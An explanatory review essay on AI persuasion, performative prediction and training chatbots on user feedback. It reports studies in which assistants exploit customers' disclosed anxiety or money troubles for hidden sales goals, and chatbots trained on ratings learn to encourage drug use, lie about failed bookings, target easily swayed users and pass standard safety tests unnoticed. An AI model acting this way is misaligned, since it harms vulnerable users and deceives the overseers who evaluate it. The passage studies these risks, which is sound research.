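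The coaching gave the debaters something close to a reward model's training data. Over two four-hour sessions, they could reread their own conversations and see how much each one had changed the listener's view and what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and used about 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could easily be chance.

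When the researchers held the AI to speeds and message lengths similar to those of the coached debaters, its lead over them fell from 4.1 points to zero. Normally, the AI wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Under these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell by nearly 12 points each, while their sense of being understood fell by about seven.

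The slower AI lost its advantage even though it could still read and respond to everything the participant wrote. This suggests that the AI had been more persuasive mainly because it made more arguments, not because it understood each participant better. The test isn't perfect, since shorter messages also leave less room for tailoring.

The fourth experiment measured an action, donating to charity. Participants talked to either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of their £1 bonus. The researchers instructed the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. Compared with a control group that chatted about something else, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and the AI increased it by 21.3p. The share of people who gave anything was six percentage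 points higher with the AI than with the canvassers.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants got a new chance to donate, about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. So a single conversation with a persuasive AI has little influence on what a person does months later. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effect, a question that matters more for an assistant people use every day. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cautions that persuasive ability may be hard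 to turn into meaningful effects outside the laboratory.

### Why studies of personalisation disagree

Some experiments have found that personalisation makes AI more persuasive. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of them. In debates run by Salvi and colleagues (2025), GPT-4 was about as persuasive as human opponents, and more persuasive when it had personal information about the other debater. Matz and colleagues (2024) found that personalised messages written by language models outperformed generic ones. But Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found that microtargeted political messages were little more persuasive than a generic one.

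The blog of Beppe Grillo, an Italian comedian and politician, describes a 2026 experiment in *Scientific Reports* that tested a chatbot's recommendations for a paid service. When the chatbot's arguments were close to people's own moral values, they were more likely to accept its recommendation, were willing to pay more for the service, and felt that the chatbot understood them better. The blog gives no effect sizes, so it is weak evidence about how much the matching mattered. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* offers an explanation for this kind of result: an argument may "feel right" to people when it is consistent with what they already believe.

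One reason for the disagreement is that personalisation can only help if different people respond to different messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that message A moves half of a system's users by 10 points and the other half by 8, while message B does the reverse. If everyone receives the same message, the average shift is 9 points. If the system always knows which half a person belongs to, the average shift is 10. If it guesses correctly with probability *q*, it gains

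10*q* + 8(1 − *q*) − 9 = 2*q* − 1

points over sending everyone the same message. A system that is right three times out of four gains half a point. Better predictions raise *q*, but the gain can never exceed one point, because people don't differ enough in how they respond. Hackenburg and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their small 2025 result, which fits theories in which political arguments affect most people in much the same way. Their 2026 results are consistent with this, since the AI's lead was statistically significant on all ten issues and in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined.

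The measured benefit of personalisation also depends on what researchers compare. The *Scientific Reports* experiment compared arguments that matched people's values with arguments that matched them less well. In the invented example, that comparison would show a difference of 2 points (10 against 8), twice the 1-point gain over sending everyone the same message. A company deciding whether to personalise its messages needs to know the 1-point gain.

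The content of the messages differed too. In the *Scientific Reports* experiment, the recommendation stayed essentially the same and only the framing changed. In the 2025 political conversations, a model instructed to use moral reframing made fewer factual claims than one instructed to use facts. Leaving out facts may have reduced its persuasiveness more than appealing to the listener's values increased it.

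Conversation makes the effect of personal data harder to isolate. A model with no stored information about someone can still respond to their objections, so even the "non-personalised" conversations in 2025 were partly tailored. In the same study, a conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 points for GPT-4.5. Some of that difference may come from adapting to the listener and some from having room for more facts, but the experiment doesn't separate the two. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* also suggests that conversations may be more persuasive than one-off messages, and notes that effectiveness depends on the setting.

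People may also resist less when they know they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which participants discussed matters of opinion with a language model, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, often because they thought it couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed, so they saw little point in arguing with it. This advantage comes from people's beliefs about AI in general, so a chatbot can have it without any knowledge of the user.

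Results for opinions don't necessarily apply to actions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated, and conversations full of information did less to move people to political action. Personal data could matter more for everyday advice. In one trial of AI advice, personalisation raised the share of people who followed it by about 4 percentage points. Advice about a job or a health problem is more useful when it takes account of a person's circumstances, so personalisation may increase compliance by improving the advice as well as making it sound more convincing.

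Finally, the 2025 study used only survey answers as personal data. A chatbot that someone has used for a year may have a record of their worries, habits and past decisions, including which suggestions they followed. That record could have a larger effect than the small one the study found from a dozen facts. However, hundreds of survey answers barely improved the accuracy of digital twins, which is a reason not to assume the effect would be much larger.

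### Targeting people's vulnerabilities

A system might gain little on average from tailoring its arguments to each user but still take advantage of someone who says they are frightened or short of money. Jiang and colleagues tested whether AI customer assistants do this when the company deploying them (the operator) gives them a hidden sales goal.

The researchers wrote 540 everyday scenarios in areas such as health, travel and finance, each with two options. In one, an airline customer had to choose between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund. For each scenario, they first asked each model 20 times which option it would choose, and kept the scenario for that model only if at least 80% of its clear answers agreed. They then told the model to steer the customer towards the other option, against what it would otherwise have recommended.

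The customer's message also contained one personal statement. In some versions it revealed a vulnerability, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now", and in matched versions it stated the opposite. Two other language models judged whether each of the 619,600 replies pushed the operator's option, and whether it used the personal statement as a reason or as pressure to accept it. Human annotators checked 300 of the replies. The researchers then calculated

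targeting = (*V*<sub>goal</sub> − *V*<sub>no goal</sub>) − (*C*<sub>goal</sub> − *C*<sub>no goal</sub>)

where *V* is the share of replies that exploited the statement when the customer revealed a vulnerability, and *C* is the share that exploited the opposite statement. The subtraction removes any rise in pressure that the goal would cause whatever the customer had said.

| What the customer disclosed | Targeting with a simple goal | Targeting with an incentive |
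|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 6.7 points | 11.6 points |
| Lack of money | 10.4 points | 15.8 points |
| Little knowledge of the subject | −3.4 points | −8.4 points |
| Nobody to talk to | 0.0 points | −0.4 points |

These are averages for the nine open models. In the incentive condition, the operator promised the model 100 points for each success and instructed it to think about what the customer believed, wanted and feared. Targeting of anxiety and money worries rose by about five points. The negative numbers mean that models exploited a customer's ignorance less often than they exploited a claim to be knowledgeable.

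Models used different tactics for different vulnerabilities. They offered anxious customers relief and told customers who were short of money that the option was a saving or an investment. One assistant, instructed to get a customer to stop taking antibiotics early, described the remaining pills as an expensive precaution for someone on a tight budget.

Of the 15 models, 14 followed the operator's goal to a significant extent and 12 used anxiety or money worries to promote it. But GPT-6.1-sol promoted the operator's option in at most 2.1% of its replies under any instructions. GPT-5.4-mini often followed the goal, but it was less likely to exploit a lack of money than financial security. So more capable models aren't necessarily more exploitative, and developers can apparently train a model to resist such instructions.

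The customer supplies the relevant fact in a single sentence, so this kind of targeting doesn't depend on a large user base or a long personal history. Operators can also make the targeting harder to trace. Telling the open models to hide the goal and sound neutral cut the share of replies that promoted the option from 54% to 26%, but targeting of money worries stayed at about 10 points. Software trained to recognise exploitative replies was right 83% of the time when given both the customer's message and the reply. It was much harder to tell whether an operator's goal lay behind a reply, and detectors trained on openly stated goals did little better than chance on commercial models told to hide the goal.

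The experiment measured what the assistants wrote but not how it affected what customers did, and exploitative replies may not be effective. Jiang and colleagues cite a study by Akbulut and colleagues of 10,101 people, in which a model's tendency to manipulate didn't reliably predict how well its manipulation worked. Jiang and colleagues also cite work by Williams and colleagues in which models learned during training to target the users most open to manipulation, without an operator telling them to.

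In an experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2026), which Jiang and colleagues also describe, participants were advised by GPT-4o-based systems with a hidden objective. Their odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. The result concerns hidden objectives in general, so it doesn't show how much more effective an adviser becomes when it exploits something a person has disclosed.

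## Can a system improve its predictions by changing the people it predicts?

A prediction that reaches the person it concerns can change what that person does. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a video platform that prominently displays the videos it predicts a visitor will like, which makes the visitor more likely to watch them. Predictions can also make themselves wrong. When a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and fill it.

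Researchers call it performative prediction when a model's predictions influence the people they are about. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), this happens whenever a model makes predictions about people, and it is sometimes the purpose, as when predicting an illness helps to prevent it.

If accuracy is the target, performative effects give a system two ways to improve its score. It can learn to predict people as they are, or it can change them to make them easier to predict. The second is steering, which means changing people's behaviour to match a prediction or raise a score. In the feedback loop, better predictions lead to more influence. Steering would add a link from influence back to better predictions, even without new users.

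### How steering lowers prediction error

Suppose a system predicts whether someone will take a job. It states a probability *q*, and its loss is the squared difference between *q* and the outcome, which is 1 if the person takes the job and 0 if they don't. If the true probability is *p*, the average loss is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The term (*q* − *p*)² is the error in the forecast, and it disappears when the system predicts the true probability. The term *p*(1 − *p*) remains even then, because the person's choice is still uncertain, but steering can reduce this loss.

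The system's average loss is 0.25 for a user who is undecided (*p* = 0.5). If the system pushes that user to either *p* = 0.9 or *p* = 0.1, the average loss falls to 0.09, a 64% reduction. The reduction is the same whether or not the job would be good for the user.

A system can achieve the same improvement by obtaining better information. Perhaps half of the people who look undecided are really at 0.9 and the other half at 0.1. A system that finds out which group each person is in also reduces its average loss to 0.09, without changing anyone. We therefore can't tell from the accuracy score alone whether a system has learned more about people or steered them.

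Under this formula, a system that can make only small changes gains most by pushing people further in the direction they already lean. Moving someone from 50% to 51% lowers the loss by only 0.0001, while moving someone from 80% to 81% lowers it by 0.0061, about 60 times as much.

Some useful influence makes people harder to predict. In one of Athey and colleagues' college trials, for example, reminders raised the share of students who filed on time from 38% to 50%. That change would have increased the loss of a forecast based only on the average rate from 0.236 to 0.25. A system trained only for accuracy would therefore have had a reason not to send the reminders, while one trained for influence would have sent them.

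### What happens when developers keep retraining

Developers often respond to changes in behaviour by retraining their models on recent data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) works out where this retraining leads. One of its examples has two groups of people, one leaning towards an action and the other away from it, and each forecast shifts behaviour slightly towards what it predicts.

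The table applies their formula to the group that leans towards the action, using invented numbers. Without a forecast, 70% of this group would act. For each percentage point that a published forecast is above 50%, the share who act rises by 0.2 percentage points.

| Forecast | Predicted share who act | Actual share who act | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private, so it influences nobody | 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
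| Published for the first time | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| After repeated retraining | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Best possible score | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

After the first forecast, the developer sees that 74% acted and raises the forecast to match, which pushes the share up again. The forecast settles at 75%, which is exactly the share who then act. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining it on the data it produces would leave it unchanged. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data never contradicts them.

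Ordinary retraining still shifts one group's behaviour by five points, although nothing in the training rewards the shift. The other group moves by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the gap between the groups grows from 40 points to 50.

To get the best possible score, the system must deliberately exaggerate. When it forecasts that 83.3% of the group will act, only 76.7% do, but the forecast makes people predictable enough to more than offset the error. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the field's goal as finding models that work well on the data they bring about, and the exaggerated forecast meets that standard.

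Retraining doesn't always lead to a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it does under certain mathematical conditions, including that small changes to the model have only small effects on people. Even a stable model can perform badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that search for a stable model end up with the worst possible score.

### When many people rely on the same forecast

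Economists debated this problem long before machine learning. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would invalidate itself by changing what people did. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true. Their argument requires only that the outcome changes without jumps as the forecast changes. If both range from 0 to 1, a plot of the outcome against the forecast is an unbroken curve that must meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast.

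More than one forecast may come true if it is announced. Suppose a trusted forecaster predicts how many customers will withdraw their savings from a bank. If the forecast is 10%, people stay calm and 10% withdraw, but if it is 90%, people panic and 90% withdraw. Both forecasts have an average squared error of 0.09 per customer, but the bank may survive only if the forecast is 10%.

Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* explores this question through a story about a general-purpose forecasting system. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* lists some of the dangers in the story: the system's forecasts move share prices and votes, and it might nudge the world towards whatever is easiest to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, cite a related example from Armstrong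 and O'Rorke, in which publicly predicting that an asset will rise in value makes it rise.

A personal assistant could have a similar effect on one user. If someone often asked it what they were likely to do next, and then did it, their behaviour would become more regular, and the assistant would base its later predictions on that more regular record.

### What training would teach a system to steer?

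Steering people can improve a system's score even if training never teaches the system to do it. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if a behaviour would improve performance, but "hidden" if the system wouldn't learn that behaviour from its training method even with unlimited experience. Whether the incentive stays hidden depends largely on how training assigns credit for later results to earlier outputs, and on whether the system ever tries an output that changes people.

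A standard predictive model learns from recorded outcomes. Each update moves its forecast closer to what happened, without accounting for how a different forecast might have changed the outcome. In the example above, this training leads to a forecast of 75%. A reinforcement learning system that tried many forecasts and repeated those that produced the lowest loss could find 83.3%.

When people respond immediately, a system can learn from rewards that arrive soon after its actions. If the reward is a click, the few seconds after each suggestion are enough to learn which suggestions produce clicks. Changing someone's tastes so that they click more next month is harder to learn, because the training has to connect next month's clicks to today's recommendations.

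Krueger and colleagues tested this with two simple tasks. In one, a model predicted two random numbers that averaged zero, so the best forecast was zero for both. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one, the other stopped varying in the next round and became easier to predict. In the other task, a model repeatedly chose between cooperating and defecting. Defecting earned half a point more in the current round but reduced the next round's reward by a full point. The researchers set the training to reward only the current round, so a model that cooperated was responding to an incentive that was supposed to be hidden.

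Models trained with standard methods almost never exploited the hidden incentive. They did so more often when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many models in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Models that had made their own future easier scored better and were copied, even though each model's training ignored the future. This happened more often with larger populations and more frequent replacement.

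Limiting training to immediate rewards didn't always stop the model from cooperating either. In three out of five runs with Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. The model tended to repeat its previous move, so it was often cooperating again when it received the benefit of having cooperated in the round before. Q-learning then credited that benefit to the current move instead of the previous one.

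Companies do something like population-based training when they test several versions of a recommender and keep the one with the best results. If each version keeps the same users for months, a version that makes its users more predictable will have an advantage. If the company reassigns users every day, other versions get most of that benefit. This is an inference from the simple tasks, and it doesn't show that any company has selected a recommender for steering users.

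### Simulated recommenders

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. In their simulation, showing someone an article always increased their interest in its topic, and people used the service more if they liked what it put at the top. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed users' interests further and faster. The mix of users changed too, often until only one type remained. Recommenders trained this way caused more change than equally accurate ones trained without it, but only when accuracy exceeded 60%. This suggests that a system has to be fairly capable before it can exploit the incentive.

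*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a recommender trained for immediate engagement with one trained by reinforcement learning for engagement over a longer period. The simulated users gradually adopted tastes that were easier to satisfy with the content they expected to see. Users with certain tastes also chose less randomly, so a recommender could raise engagement by moving users towards those tastes.

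The researchers then scored the items users chose against three sets of tastes: the users' tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender trained for | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Longer-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |

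In the simulation, training for longer-term engagement raised engagement by 31%, but the content users received had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. This doesn't prove harm, since people can be glad that their tastes have changed. The recommender trained for immediate engagement also shifted users' tastes, though by less, so short-term training doesn't prevent such shifts. Adding a penalty for them greatly reduced them.

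Both simulations show what could happen if people respond as the researchers assumed. Krueger and colleagues built the changes in users' interests into their simulation, and Carroll and colleagues chose a set-up in which reinforcement learning would act on the incentive to manipulate preferences. Neither study shows how large the effect is among real users.

### Steering on purpose

A company could also deliberately push people's behaviour towards its predictions. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) describes a fictitious platform that wants to sell predictions of risky driving to an insurer. The platform predicts how much each driver in a sample will use its app while driving over the next week. During that week, it sends more notifications to drivers it expects to use the app heavily and fewer to the others. The insurer then compares the predictions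 with the drivers' behaviour and finds them very accurate.

In this scenario, the average squared error is

error = noise + (average effect of the push + bias)² + variance

Noise is the unpredictable variation between drivers. Bias is the true average without a push minus the model's average prediction. Variance measures how much the model's predictions would change if the company trained it on a different sample. If drivers would use the app for 20% of their journeys without a push but the model predicts 30%, the bias is −10 points. Notifications that raise usage by 10 points cancel the bias and make the prediction accurate, but they also make the driving more dangerous.

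A push can also reduce the noise by making drivers behave more alike, but it can't remove the variance. More training data does reduce the variance, and a more accurate model needs a smaller push to reach the same score. Data and pushing are partly substitutes, so a company with poor predictions has more to gain from pushing people towards them. Shmueli and Tafti point out that the insurer probably couldn't detect the scheme with an ordinary randomised test, because the drivers the platform had pushed would be spread across both groups.

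A firm can improve its predictions by changing its users only if it has enough influence over them. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) defines performative power as a firm's ability to cause change in the people who use its system. A firm with little performative power can do no better than predict from current data. In the paper's theoretical model, monopolies have the most performative power, personalisation increases it, and competition reduces it. The size of the personalisation effect has to be measured, and in the large political persuasion experiments it was small.

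### Do real recommenders make people more predictable?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made the best-known version of this claim. In a 2019 passage that Shmueli and Tafti quote, he says that algorithms designed to maximise clicks do so by changing users' preferences to make them more predictable. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on. His claim fits the arithmetic of the squared-error score, but it isn't evidence that recommenders have had this effect, and Shmueli and Tafti say that they offer no new evidence. Carroll and colleagues, who include Russell, write that the extent of undesirable influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured".

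Sceptics in online discussions among AI safety researchers say they can't trace the claim to its origin. They also distinguish a system that changes preferences because training rewarded it for doing so from one that changes them as a by-product of predicting them well. Retraining can cause the second kind of change, as the 75% forecast shows, but a system that has learned to change preferences would search for new ways to do it. Another objection is that recommenders may become repetitive by sorting people into types, without changing what those people want.

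It is hard to tell from a platform's own records whether it has improved its predictions by changing its users, because accuracy might also rise if the model improves or unpredictable users leave. Suppose half of the users have a 0.5 probability of taking an action and half have a 0.9 probability. The average squared loss is at best 0.17, but if the first half leave, it falls to 0.09 although nobody has changed. Testing the predictions more rigorously doesn't solve the problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model can shape what happens and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

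A restricted choice can also look like a change in taste. Ontañón and Zhu (2021), in *The Personalization Paradox*, imagine that Netflix wrongly concludes that a viewer likes only science fiction and recommends nothing else. She watches more of it because she is offered little else, and this seems to confirm the prediction. To find out whether her tastes have changed, someone would have to observe her choosing from a wider selection.

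Some evidence comes from real people. Ontañón and Zhu cite an experiment by Arnold and colleagues in which predictive text led people to write shorter and more predictable text. This is the most direct support for the idea that predictions can make behaviour more predictable, but it concerns word choice during a writing task. It doesn't show that the writers changed lastingly, or that the software had learned to make them predictable. Carroll and colleagues also cite studies in which changing what people saw affected their behaviour, moods, beliefs and preferences. Those studies support the claim that platforms influence people, which is weaker than Russell's claim.

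Influence can also make a model of the user less accurate. In *Personalization Paradox in Behavior Change Apps*, Zhu, Dallal and colleagues (2021) gave 53 people an app that showed them artificial user profiles with higher or lower daily step counts than their own. Over 21 days, the app learned which comparisons worked for each person and adjusted the profiles to suit them. The study found some evidence that this increased motivation to exercise, with small to moderate effects.

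The team identified what they call the personalisation paradox, in which an app that adapts to a model of the user also changes the user, so the model goes out of date. They left out competition and step goals, which might have motivated people more, because these features could have distorted the preferences the app was trying to learn. The study didn't measure how quickly the model lost accuracy. But if an app makes an inactive person active, its early records become less useful for predicting what that person will do next.

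## What do AI systems learn when they are trained on users' reactions?

The recommenders in the simulations could influence people only by choosing which items to show them. A chatbot writes its own replies, so it has many more ways to affect how people react. If its developer trains it on those reactions, it may learn to give better answers, but it may also learn to flatter or mislead people if that earns the same reaction.

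User-feedback training updates a model on the ratings or behaviour of its own users. The more established method is to pay people to judge replies according to written guidelines. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, give three reasons why companies are interested in their users' reactions: the data is free, satisfied users are good for business, and a model can learn to suit individual tastes.

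### One round of training

Williams and colleagues trained chatbots in repeated rounds, each with the same four steps:

1. Users talk to the current version of the model and rate its replies.
2. The developer keeps the conversations with the highest and lowest ratings.
3. The developer updates the model so that replies like those in the best conversations become more likely, and replies like those in the worst become less likely.
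4. The updated model talks to users, and the next round begins.

In most runs, the researchers sampled 160 conversations for each type of situation and kept the top ten and the bottom ten. They trained with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which uses separate good and bad examples. This suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, because users usually rate one reply at a time instead of comparing two.

A small difference in ratings can have a large effect after several rounds. In an invented example, a model flatters the user in 10% of its replies and is frank in the rest. Users give a thumbs-up to 60% of the flattering replies and 40% of the frank ones. If each new version imitates only the replies that received a thumbs-up, the ratio of flattering to frank replies grows by a factor of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 each round. The share of flattering replies rises from 10% to 14% after one round, 46% after five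 and 86% after ten.

If users had preferred accurate replies by the same margin, those replies would have become common just as quickly. What the model learns depends on which replies users reward and which ones it happens to produce.

### What chatbots learned in four settings

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The team generated about 128,000 opening situations in four settings. In the first experiments, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning a harmful reply could get a good rating from them.

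| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for something harmful that the user wanted to do | Encourage drug use, theft and violence |
| Booking | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Claim that it had worked, discourage the user from booking, or ignore the failure |
| Action advice | A pleasant experience after taking a risk | Leave out the dangers, so that more users took the risk |
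| Politics | Agreement with the user's opinions | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinions |

In one therapy conversation, a chef who had survived an overdose was tempted to take heroin before a food critic's visit, and the trained model called taking it "a great idea". In a political conversation, the model praised Stalin when a user asked whether violence was sometimes necessary to bring about change.

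The booking software always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the model badly when it admitted the error, but they rated it well when it claimed to have reserved a table, because they gave their ratings before they could discover at the restaurant that they had no reservation. The model made this false claim even though the error message included an instruction not to provide false information.

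These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The original model behaved well in most situations, but it already tended to agree with users about politics and sometimes gave bad advice about risks. The team found similar problems when they started from other models that had been through safety training.

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of honesty or their interests. Earlier research found it in many language models, but Williams and colleagues point out that it is unclear how much comes from training on human ratings and how much from the text that models learn from first. Their experiment compares the same model before and after training on ratings, so it shows that this training can make sycophancy much worse.

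The team also let models write private notes before replying. Some notes were consistent with deliberate manipulation, but most contained distorted reasoning that justified the behaviour that training had rewarded. So a model can learn to mislead people without writing down a plan to do so.

### When ratings depend on what the user does next

The action-advice setting comes closest to training for compliance. The users were unsure whether to do something harmful and asked the chatbot for advice, and its reply affected their decision.

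Each conversation had two turns. After the chatbot's first reply, another language model judged how likely the user was to take the risk, and the program used that judgement to decide at random whether they did. Users who took the risk reported a good experience, which tended to make them rate the rest of the conversation more highly. If *p* is the chance that the user takes the risk, *a* is the later rating if they do, and *b* is the later rating if they don't, the expected later rating is

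*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* = *b* + *p*(*a* − *b*)

Whenever *a* is greater than *b*, the chatbot can increase its expected rating by raising *p*. If *a* is 9 and *b* is 6, for example, raising *p* from 30% to 80% adds 1.5 points to the expected rating. The training used the average rating across the whole conversation, so it also reinforced the first reply, which had changed the user's decision.

For example, a transplant patient asked whether it was safe to skip one dose of the medicine that prevents organ rejection. The trained model replied that missing one dose wouldn't make "a huge difference". When the patient skipped the dose and reported feeling free, the model congratulated them.

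The developer's target here was approval, but the model learned to steer users' behaviour because approval depended on it, even though the target didn't mention users' actions. Training directly for compliance would reward steering even more directly, because the reward would come from the action itself.

The direction of the influence depended on the simulation's assumptions. In the simulation, risky choices consistently led to good experiences, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. If cautious users had given the better ratings, *b* would have been greater than *a*, and the same training would have encouraged caution. In real life, skipping a pill or smoking a cigarette often feels good at first, and the damage may come long after the user has rated the conversation.

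When the team trained on conversations of up to ten turns, they saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two turns, even though longer conversations could give a model more opportunities to influence later ratings. They attribute the lack of an increase to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective, but their experiment doesn't show that.

### How a model singles out a few users

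Most people probably don't want a chatbot to encourage a relapse, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with users who mostly rated appropriate advice highly. Even when only 2% of users rated harmful replies highly, the model learned to give harmful replies to those users and behave normally with the rest.

In an example with invented ratings, gameable users rate harmful replies 9 and honest ones 4, while everyone else rates harmful replies 2 and honest ones 8. A system would get the highest ratings by giving harmful replies to gameable users and honest replies to everyone else.

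| How the model replies | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Harmful replies to everyone | 2.14 |
| Honest replies to everyone | 7.92 |
| Harmful replies only to the gameable 2% | 8.02 |

A model that can't tell users apart gets its highest average rating by being honest with everyone. If it can identify the gameable users, treating them differently raises the average by only 0.1 points, so a developer watching the average would have little reason to suspect anything.

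In the experiment, each conversation began with a short profile of the user, which let the model tell users apart. Gameable users had traits such as believing that the chatbot's advice was infallible, while the others were independent or open to criticism. The researchers tested the trained model on two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife. The model encouraged one version to explore the causes of his anger, but told the other, whose profile described him as easily swayed, to shout more often and "with even more passion and intensity".

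The profiles made the task easy, so the team tried less obvious clues in populations where half the users were gameable. In one test, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to use this arbitrary clue even faster than it had learned to use gullibility. It had therefore learned which users rewarded harmful replies, and not just to associate gullible people with manipulation.

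In the hardest tests, gameable users and other users sent identical or nearly identical opening messages, so the model had to tell them apart by how they responded during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users. With less information about users, the model targeted them less accurately and gave harmful replies to more people who would have rewarded honest advice.

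Training on paid raters carries a somewhat different risk, because a model usually knows nothing about the individual rater and so can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. With users, it can use their messages and stored history to tell which tricks work on whom. Jiang and colleagues found that some assistants exploit a vulnerability when an operator gives them a sales goal, but here the model learned to target people from the ratings alone.

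### Why standard tests missed the problem

Williams and colleagues then ran their models through two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Higher scores indicate worse behaviour.

| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
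| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Action advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The booking model lied to its users but got the same scores as before training. The action-advice model encouraged people to take dangerous risks and scored slightly better than the original. When only 2% of the therapy users were gameable, the therapy model's scores hardly changed, probably because the test questions didn't contain the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

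Another language model could often recognise harmful replies when it read conversations like those used in training. This worked for therapy and politics, where the harm was obvious, but less well for booking and action advice. The check requires access to such conversations, which outside testers don't usually have.

The team tried two ways of preventing the harm during training, and both helped only in part. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to change the model's behaviour in therapy conversations but improved its test scores, which could give developers false confidence. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but with bookings it led the model to stop lying about whether they had succeeded and talk people out of booking instead.

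### How much can simulated users show?

No real person rated any of the replies in this research, which is its main limitation. Language models simulated the users and followed instructions about which replies to rate highly. The researchers wrote those instructions to create situations in which they expected trouble. The results therefore show what this kind of training can do when some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users would reward them.

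Williams and colleagues reply that repeatedly releasing such models to real people would be expensive and, in these settings, possibly unethical. They also cite experiments by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human judgements learned to convince people that wrong answers were right. Those experiments had lower stakes and used raters instead of users, but they address part of the objection because real people did reward misleading answers.

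The team also argues that the simulated users need not be typical, because a small minority is enough to support their conclusion. This is a good answer to the objection that most people are sensible. But the simulated minority was unusually easy to learn from, since its members consistently rewarded the model for validating what they were leaning towards. Real users are less consistent and rarely rate anything, so a model might need far more conversations to learn a pattern found among only 2% of them, though a product with hundreds of millions of users could have that many.

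### Competing for customers, voters and likes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models on a simulated audience's choices instead of ratings. The audience compared two AI-written messages and chose which product to buy, which candidate to support or which social media post to like. El and Zou use the title phrase to mean giving up good behaviour in exchange for success in a competition.

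The researchers used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In each setting, a model wrote pairs of messages based on 1,024 real product descriptions, candidate biographies or news articles, with instructions to stay faithful to the source. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then judged each pair from the point of view of 20 characters. In the simpler method, the researchers trained the writing model to imitate the message that most of the characters chose. In the second, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the characters' comments on both messages.

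The table shows the results for text feedback on new products, candidates and articles. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of its contests against the original. The last two columns give the share of messages that an automated judge flagged.

| Setting and model | Gain | Behaviour flagged | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
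| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
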